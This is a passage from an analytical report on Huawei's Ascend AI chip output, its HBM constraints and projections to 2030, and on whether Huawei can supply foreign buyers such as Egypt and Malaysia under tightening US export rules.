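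IFP probably assumed that Huawei would have less memory than Epoch AI did. Its low figure equals about 270,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, which is within the range SemiAnalysis thought Chinese HBM could support in 2026. Its high figure equals about 1.1 million of the 950 chips. Epoch AI also counts chips made with foreign memory and the 950PR, which needs no HBM.

Epoch AI's total is a better guide to how many chips Huawei can ship because it includes the 950PR, which is in production. Estimates that leave out that chip are too low. But Epoch AI's total probably overstates how much work the chips can do, because it counts a 950PR the same as a 950DT, which has two and a half times the bandwidth, and doesn't account for Huawei's less mature software.

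### Huawei's case for large systems

Huawei's best reply is that customers buy whole systems, and that weaker chips can compete if enough of them work together. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910C chips, whereas Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Huawei had installed more than 300 systems of this size by September 2025, and a year later it counted more than 1,000 linked Ascend systems of all kinds. Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan agrees that the effective gap is narrowing, thanks to better packaging, optical networks and software designed together with the hardware.

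Xu said the 8,192-chip machine would have 6.7 times the computing power of the Nvidia system due in late 2026. That system has 72 chips and is now called the NVL72, though at the time Nvidia called it the NVL144 because it counted dies instead of finished chips. Huawei would therefore use about 114 times as many chips to get 6.7 times the computing power, which implies that each Nvidia chip is about 17 times as powerful as each Huawei chip.

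A bigger system can make better use of its chips, but it does not increase the number Huawei can make. The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill 39 of the full-size machines.

Such a machine's performance depends on its network. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't do this for thousands of chips, so it groups them in layers, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod and eight pods to a machine. Huawei's figure of 1 TB/s per chip is the rate at which a chip can send data into the shared network. Data for a distant chip must pass through several links, any of which may be congested.

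This design suits the many large models that consist of numerous "experts", only a few of which work on any given piece of text. Spreading the experts across more chips leaves each chip with fewer to hold and run, which partly makes up for its weakness. The gain depends on software that keeps most traffic between neighbouring chips.

Huawei has not published the figures that would show how well the network performs, such as the data rate between two halves of the machine. Xu did give speeds for running models, including 19.6 million tokens (pieces of text) a second, but these were projections made a year before the machine was due. Peddie points out that some of the numbers Huawei announced in September 2026 still need a datasheet to support them. The H100-equivalent totals are calculated from peak speeds, which chips don't reach in ordinary use.

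Huawei has the most room to improve in software. The 950 can run code written in CUDA's style, which earlier Ascends could not, and Huawei is adapting popular programming tools to its chips. Chinese AI companies short of computing power have good reason to help find and fix faults in the software. For now, Huawei's CANN is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

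Huawei's case is stronger for running finished models than for training them, because running them is easier. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models, though it and other leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia chips. A government ministry or telephone company abroad that wants to run an existing model may find an Ascend good enough, even though it is worse than a B300. The number of chips available limits foreign sales more than their quality does.

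### Projections to 2030

Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 starts with the HBM that China can make domestically. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's monthly wafer starts for HBM: 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. The forecast has Huawei's share of that memory falling from 75% to 65% over the period, as rivals such as Cambricon and Alibaba make more chips. It also has XMC making a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, all of it for Huawei. It assumes that silicon and packaging do not run short first.

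| Case | Main assumption | Huawei, in H100-equivalents | Comparison with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | CXMT expands as forecast | just under 1 million | about 1% of 2028 output |
| 2028, with smuggling | Huawei smuggles ten times its domestic supply of HBM | about 11 million | about 11% of 2028 output |
| 2030, optimistic | China starts 600,000 HBM wafers a month | 12 to 18 million | 12% to 18% of 2028 output |

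Epoch AI calls the smuggling scenario implausible. The memory would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price, and Huawei would need to obtain it every year to keep production at that level.

The rough calculation for 2030 assumes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the 980, for which no specifications existed, and that the 980 has four times the FP4 performance planned for the 960. Even then, Huawei would produce less computing power in 2030 than Nvidia does in 2026. But its output of 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents would be 14 to 20 times its 2026 total, enough to matter to buyers outside China. Of the forecasts, this one best supports the eventual replacement view, and it depends on China's memory industry expanding very fast.

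By 2028, the weaker performance of Huawei's chips holds the company back almost as much as the shortage of memory does. Epoch AI splits the gap in computing power into two parts, the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power it gets from each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

CXMT's expansion shrinks the memory gap from 73 times to 11, but Nvidia is moving to chips that do far more computation per gigabyte. Epoch AI's central guess for Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main chip of 2028, is 38 PFLOPS at FP4 with 256 GB of memory, compared with the 4 PFLOPS and 288 GB planned for Huawei's Ascend 960. Huawei does somewhat better on bandwidth, where its output rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

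Huawei has few ways to match those gains. TSMC's process for Rubin fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, twice as many as SMIC's best process in mass production. SMIC's next process will probably fit only about 20% more. Most of the doubling Huawei promises each generation must therefore come from larger dies or more dies in each chip, which makes manufacturing faults more likely and more expensive. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but the first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic.

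Launching the 960 sooner would barely change these totals, because Epoch AI already assumes that it will be Huawei's main chip in 2028. Switching early could even reduce total computing power in 2027, while HBM is scarce. The 960DT has twice the FP8 speed of the 950DT but three times the memory of the 96 GB version that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026. Huawei could therefore make fewer chips from the same supply of HBM, with a third less computing power in total.

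The 960PR could make more difference if, like the 950PR, it doesn't use HBM. The 1% forecast for 2028 excludes chips without HBM, although in 2026 they provide about three times as much computing power as the chips with Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 of them in 2028, at the 960's planned FP8 speed, would add about 760,000 H100-equivalents and bring Huawei to just under 2% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's published memory specifications of a plan to make the 960PR without HBM, but it thinks a severe enough shortage could change the roadmap.

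## How many chips are left for buyers outside China

Kessler's projection that "most or all" of Huawei's 2025 output would stay in China has proved more accurate than his estimate of how much Huawei would produce. A year later, Chinese buyers were still taking nearly everything. Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out there by August 2026 and that domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200.

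### Demand inside China

In September Xu told reporters that Ascend production was far from meeting Chinese demand and that Huawei had no plans for a full-scale push abroad. He urged his suppliers to work faster and make more, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), roughly "Huawei's AI chips: not enough to sell", an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. He also said that, going by the data Huawei could collect, Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China. Huawei disclosed neither a market share nor a method, and Nvidia was selling so little in China that overtaking it there would not have been difficult.

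Xu expects the worldwide shortage of AI chips to last until about 2029, and perhaps longer in China, according to another Huxiu report on the same session. Until then, he said, Huawei will put domestic customers first and sell small quantities overseas. If he is right, Huawei will have no surplus for about three years, so any chips it exports will reduce the supply to Chinese customers.

Some of those customers are very large. Xu said that China's leading AI laboratories now need clusters of around 200,000 chips to train their biggest models. One cluster of that size would take 13% of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects for 2026. DeepSeek plans to use 160,000 chips in Inner Mongolia, which is half the number of 950DTs expected that year.

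Prices have also risen. Huxiu reports that the 950PR went from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, and that quotes for the 950DT rose by 20% to 50% in two months. It attributes the increases mainly to the cost of HBM, so they don't reflect demand alone, but they have not left Huawei with unsold stock. Huawei also can't easily make extra chips for export. Yu Chengdong, another Huawei executive, conceded that China's advanced factories cannot meet the demand for both phone processors and AI chips.

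Beijing might still let Huawei export some Ascend chips. By holding back purchases of the H200, it has already shown that it will leave Chinese companies short of computing power for a strategic purpose. Supplying a first foreign government with Ascends would suggest that American controls had failed and give Huawei a customer it could point to when selling to others. A couple of thousand chips is a small sacrifice for those benefits, but exporting 200,000 would deprive a Chinese laboratory of its training cluster.

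### Huawei's offers abroad

Huawei has been trying to sell Ascend chips abroad since at least 2025, but none of the efforts below is known to have led to a completed sale by December 2026.

| Date | Buyer or market | Ascend chips | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Malaysia, national AI servers | 3,000 | Announcement withdrawn |
| 2025 | Gulf and Southeast Asia | about 2,000 | No completed deal |
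| June 2026 | Huawei's own cloud in Latin America | not stated | Under study |
| August 2026 | Egyptian government | 2,008 | Bid submitted |
| September 2026 | Malaysia, sovereign AI project | not stated | Nothing signed |

Deputy minister Teo Nie Ching announced Malaysia's first plan, which was to install 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks about a day later without explaining why.

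Huawei's other offers that year were no larger. *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia only its second-best model because it was making too few 910Cs. That year, Huawei could still draw on a stockpile of Taiwanese dies and Korean memory.

Huawei is considering renting out access to its Ascend chips in Latin America while keeping the chips itself. Mark Chen, who runs its cloud business there, confirmed this but gave no timeline, and he described the 950 family as "still in the early stages" of deployment in China. Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, also names Alibaba and ByteDance among the Chinese buyers of the 950PR, so a data centre in São Paulo would compete with two of China's largest technology companies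 for the same hardware.

Huawei's bid in Egypt is its most detailed offer. It proposed 1,408 of its 950DT chips for training models, plus 600 chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, for two clusters to run the models, and promised to finish in 12 months. The centres would support military, surveillance and public-sector work, including a national population database, according to *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026). The State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Cairo.

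Soon after Xi left, Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt AI data centre built on Nvidia technology (Lee, 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). Tanner probably describes the same project in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt*. It is much bigger than the project Huawei bid for, and its announcement does not settle who will build the government's own centres.

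The episode gives the market-share argument some support. Washington answered a Huawei bid by offering American chips, and Egypt chose Nvidia for its largest project. If the United States had refused to sell, Huawei's 2,008 chips might have been the best offer available. But the case also shows that a buyer can use a small Huawei bid to get Washington's attention, whether or not it intends to accept the bid.

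Malaysia's government returned to Huawei in September, leaning towards its Ascend chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project meant to give it more control over national data, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). It was considering the 910C because the 950 was still in limited production (Stan, *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports*, 2026).

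Malaysia's budget sets a rough upper limit on its order. If it spent the whole budget on chips at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, it would get just under 25,000. That is less than 2% of Huawei's expected output for 2026 but almost 6% of its 910Cs. The 910Cs depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, so Huawei could not easily replace any it exported.

Some Ascend chips may already be in use abroad. Xu said in September that Huawei was supplying a limited number of overseas customers, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site citing The Register. So the public record of bids probably misses some shipments, though Huawei says the quantities are small.

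### What it would take to replace a Gulf order

If all the chips offered to Egypt were 950s, the FP4 ratio of 6.75 means that they would match about 300 B300s:

2,008 ÷ 6.75 ≈ 297

Huawei's chips compare better on memory bandwidth. A 950DT has half the bandwidth of a B300, so 2,008 of them would equal about 1,000 B300s on that measure.

American sales to the Gulf are far larger. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports to G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. It said both companies could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell family, which includes the B300. The wording is slightly ambiguous, but it most naturally means up to 35,000 for each company, or 70,000 in total.

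| To replace | 950s needed to match FP4 speed | 950DTs needed to match bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 B300s (one buyer) | about 236,000 | 70,000 |
| 70,000 B300s (both buyers) | about 473,000 | 140,000 |

Matching one Gulf buyer's allowance in FP4 compute would take 22% of the Huawei 950s that Epoch AI expects for 2026, and matching both Gulf buyers' allowances would take 44%. Even matching one buyer's allowance in bandwidth instead would take 35 times as many chips as Huawei offered Egypt.

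The Gulf can now buy more chips than these allowances indicate. According to Adeli, the Commerce Department moved the United Arab Emirates into the same export group as close American allies in July 2026, so G42 no longer needs individual approvals for Nvidia and AMD chips. Huawei could not have made a comparable offer in 2026 without taking hundreds of thousands of chips from Chinese customers, so it could not immediately replace US suppliers for buyers of this size.

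### Tighter rules in Southeast Asia

Southeast Asia is the closest there is to a real test of how buyers respond when American chips become harder to get. The US tightened its chip rules for the region in stages during 2026, mostly to stop Chinese companies from obtaining or renting Nvidia chips through third countries.

On 31 May the Commerce Department clarified that advanced chips need an export licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China or Macau, wherever the buyer is. In July the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had drawn up a list of approved customers in Asia and stepped up its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. More than half of its previous customers there did not make the list, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list*. They can reapply if they make changes, but Nvidia has not published its criteria.

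The broadest change, the new licensing rule for four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, took effect on 19 November. It also covers chips that change hands within those countries, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Anywhere in the world, an exporter also needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

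The rule defines "significant" by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The threshold is 12 million per data centre, or about 760 H100s. The chips Huawei offered Egypt would total about 16 million if they were all 950s. The offer is tiny next to a Gulf purchase, but Washington considers a cluster that size worth controlling when the user is Chinese.

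Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. In a statement issued with the rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from evading existing limits through remote access, and that the bureau still wants the world to adopt American technology (BIS, 2026).

Within a week, Nvidia halted server shipments in the region. Dell and Supermicro told buyers that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). As of 26 November, it was unclear whether the halt was permanent or would end once the companies had worked out how to comply.

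The Next Web argued in July that cutting off so many buyers "hands business to anyone able to supply comparable compute", which increasingly means Chinese chipmakers. Huawei would have difficulty supplying that much. It was already rationing chips among Chinese customers, and a Malaysian operator that loses an order for 10,000 B300s would need 67,500 Ascend 950s to match their combined FP4 speed.

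Buyers also have alternatives to Huawei. The November rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States from the new country requirements if the exporter reports the sale, so a bank in Jakarta that cannot import Nvidia servers can still rent them from an American cloud company with a data centre in the region. Some operators may wait for a licence, particularly if they expect approval and have no Chinese tenants. Renting does not suit a government that wants to own its hardware and keep its data out of American hands, and such a government is Huawei's most likely customer.

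Malaysia's sovereign project fits that description, but it is weak evidence that restrictions drive buyers to Huawei. The government was already leaning towards the 910C two months before the country-wide licence requirement began in November. Nvidia's new vetting may have made American supply look less reliable, but Malaysia also wanted control over its national data, and would have wanted it under looser rules too. If Malaysia signs now, the licence requirement will look like the cause even though the preference came first.

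It is too early to judge the effect of the November rule from sales. Huawei allowed itself a year to build Egypt's centres, so a buyer who turned to it in late November would probably have little in place before the second half of 2027.

### American warnings against using Ascends

A buyer who chooses Huawei also takes a legal risk. In 2025 the Trump administration warned that using the 910C anywhere in the world could violate US export rules. Washington claims authority over some foreign-made chips because their makers used American technology. That claim is strongest for the 910C because there is evidence that Huawei obtained many of its dies from TSMC through shell companies. Stan notes that no government has yet openly defied the warning.

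Under the new licensing rules, Malaysia needs US approval for most Nvidia imports, so it has more reason to heed this warning and avoid provoking the United States. The warning is a weaker threat to a company that Washington has already refused, because that company has fewer American chips left to lose. Restrictions can therefore discourage a government from buying Ascends while encouraging some private companies in the same country to try them.

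### Whether a small foothold is enough

Defenders of the market-share argument can accept all of these numbers and still argue that Huawei could lock in foreign buyers without selling many chips. Twenty projects the size of Egypt's would take about 40,000 chips, less than 3% of Huawei's expected output for 2026, so Huawei could supply them without much harm to its Chinese customers.

Adeli describes how a government's dependence might grow from there, as its chip supplier goes on to provide software, cloud systems, security, maintenance and later generations of hardware. If a civil registry runs on that equipment, replacing the supplier means moving a system that the state cannot switch off. Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026) compares the bid to the strategy that took Huawei from near obscurity to the top of the network equipment market,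 and Huang drew the same comparison with 5G.

The comparison holds for customers, because Huawei already sells telecoms equipment to many governments that want AI data centres. It knows their officials and engineers, and can offer to build the whole project. Governments also keep systems for a long time and may care more about price, speed of delivery or political independence than about the fastest chip.

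The comparison with Huawei's telecom expansion fails because its supply of AI chips is limited. When Huawei was winning telecom networks, it could buy chips from TSMC and American companies, so it could fill larger repeat orders from satisfied customers. A ministry that likes its first 2,000 Ascend chips will have to compete with DeepSeek and ByteDance for the next 20,000, and by Xu's forecast that competition will last until about 2029.

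In telecoms, Huawei also had equipment that was competitive with that of Ericsson and Nokia, often at a lower price, and no large American company made a full alternative. But in AI chips it is well behind Nvidia, the American market leader. Mobile operators also had a technical reason to stay with one supplier, because early 5G equipment had to work closely with the 4G equipment already installed. A government that uses Huawei's AI chips, however, can install Nvidia servers alongside them and move its work across as the software allows.

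DeepSeek has released tools that let developers use the same Python interface on Nvidia and Ascend chips, Huxiu reports. This helps Huawei win customers, but it also lets them switch back to Nvidia more easily. Most of this software work is happening in China. Nvidia warned investors in August that its absence from that market was helping rivals gain customers and developers. Exporting more American chips to Egypt or Malaysia would do little to stop that shift.

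The Gulf offers some evidence of how much an early foothold is worth. Chinese technology companies have signed dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates since 2018, including one in 2020 for Huawei to develop Arabic-language AI with the Saudis. Yet the largest with a published value is a $206 million joint venture, and much of the activity is in surveillance and smart-city systems, according to Lee. Humain and G42 still chose American chips when Washington allowed the sales. Few of the Chinese agreements involved large data centres, however, so they created weaker ties than an Ascend cluster might.

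Even in telecoms, dependence on Huawei has not been permanent, though ending it has been expensive. Britain decided in 2020 to remove the company's equipment from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. A government with a few thousand Ascend chips would have much less to replace, and would probably need new ones within seven years anyway. Huawei's foothold matters most where the chips come with a database, a surveillance system and the only engineers who know how to run them, which is close to what Huawei has offered Egypt.
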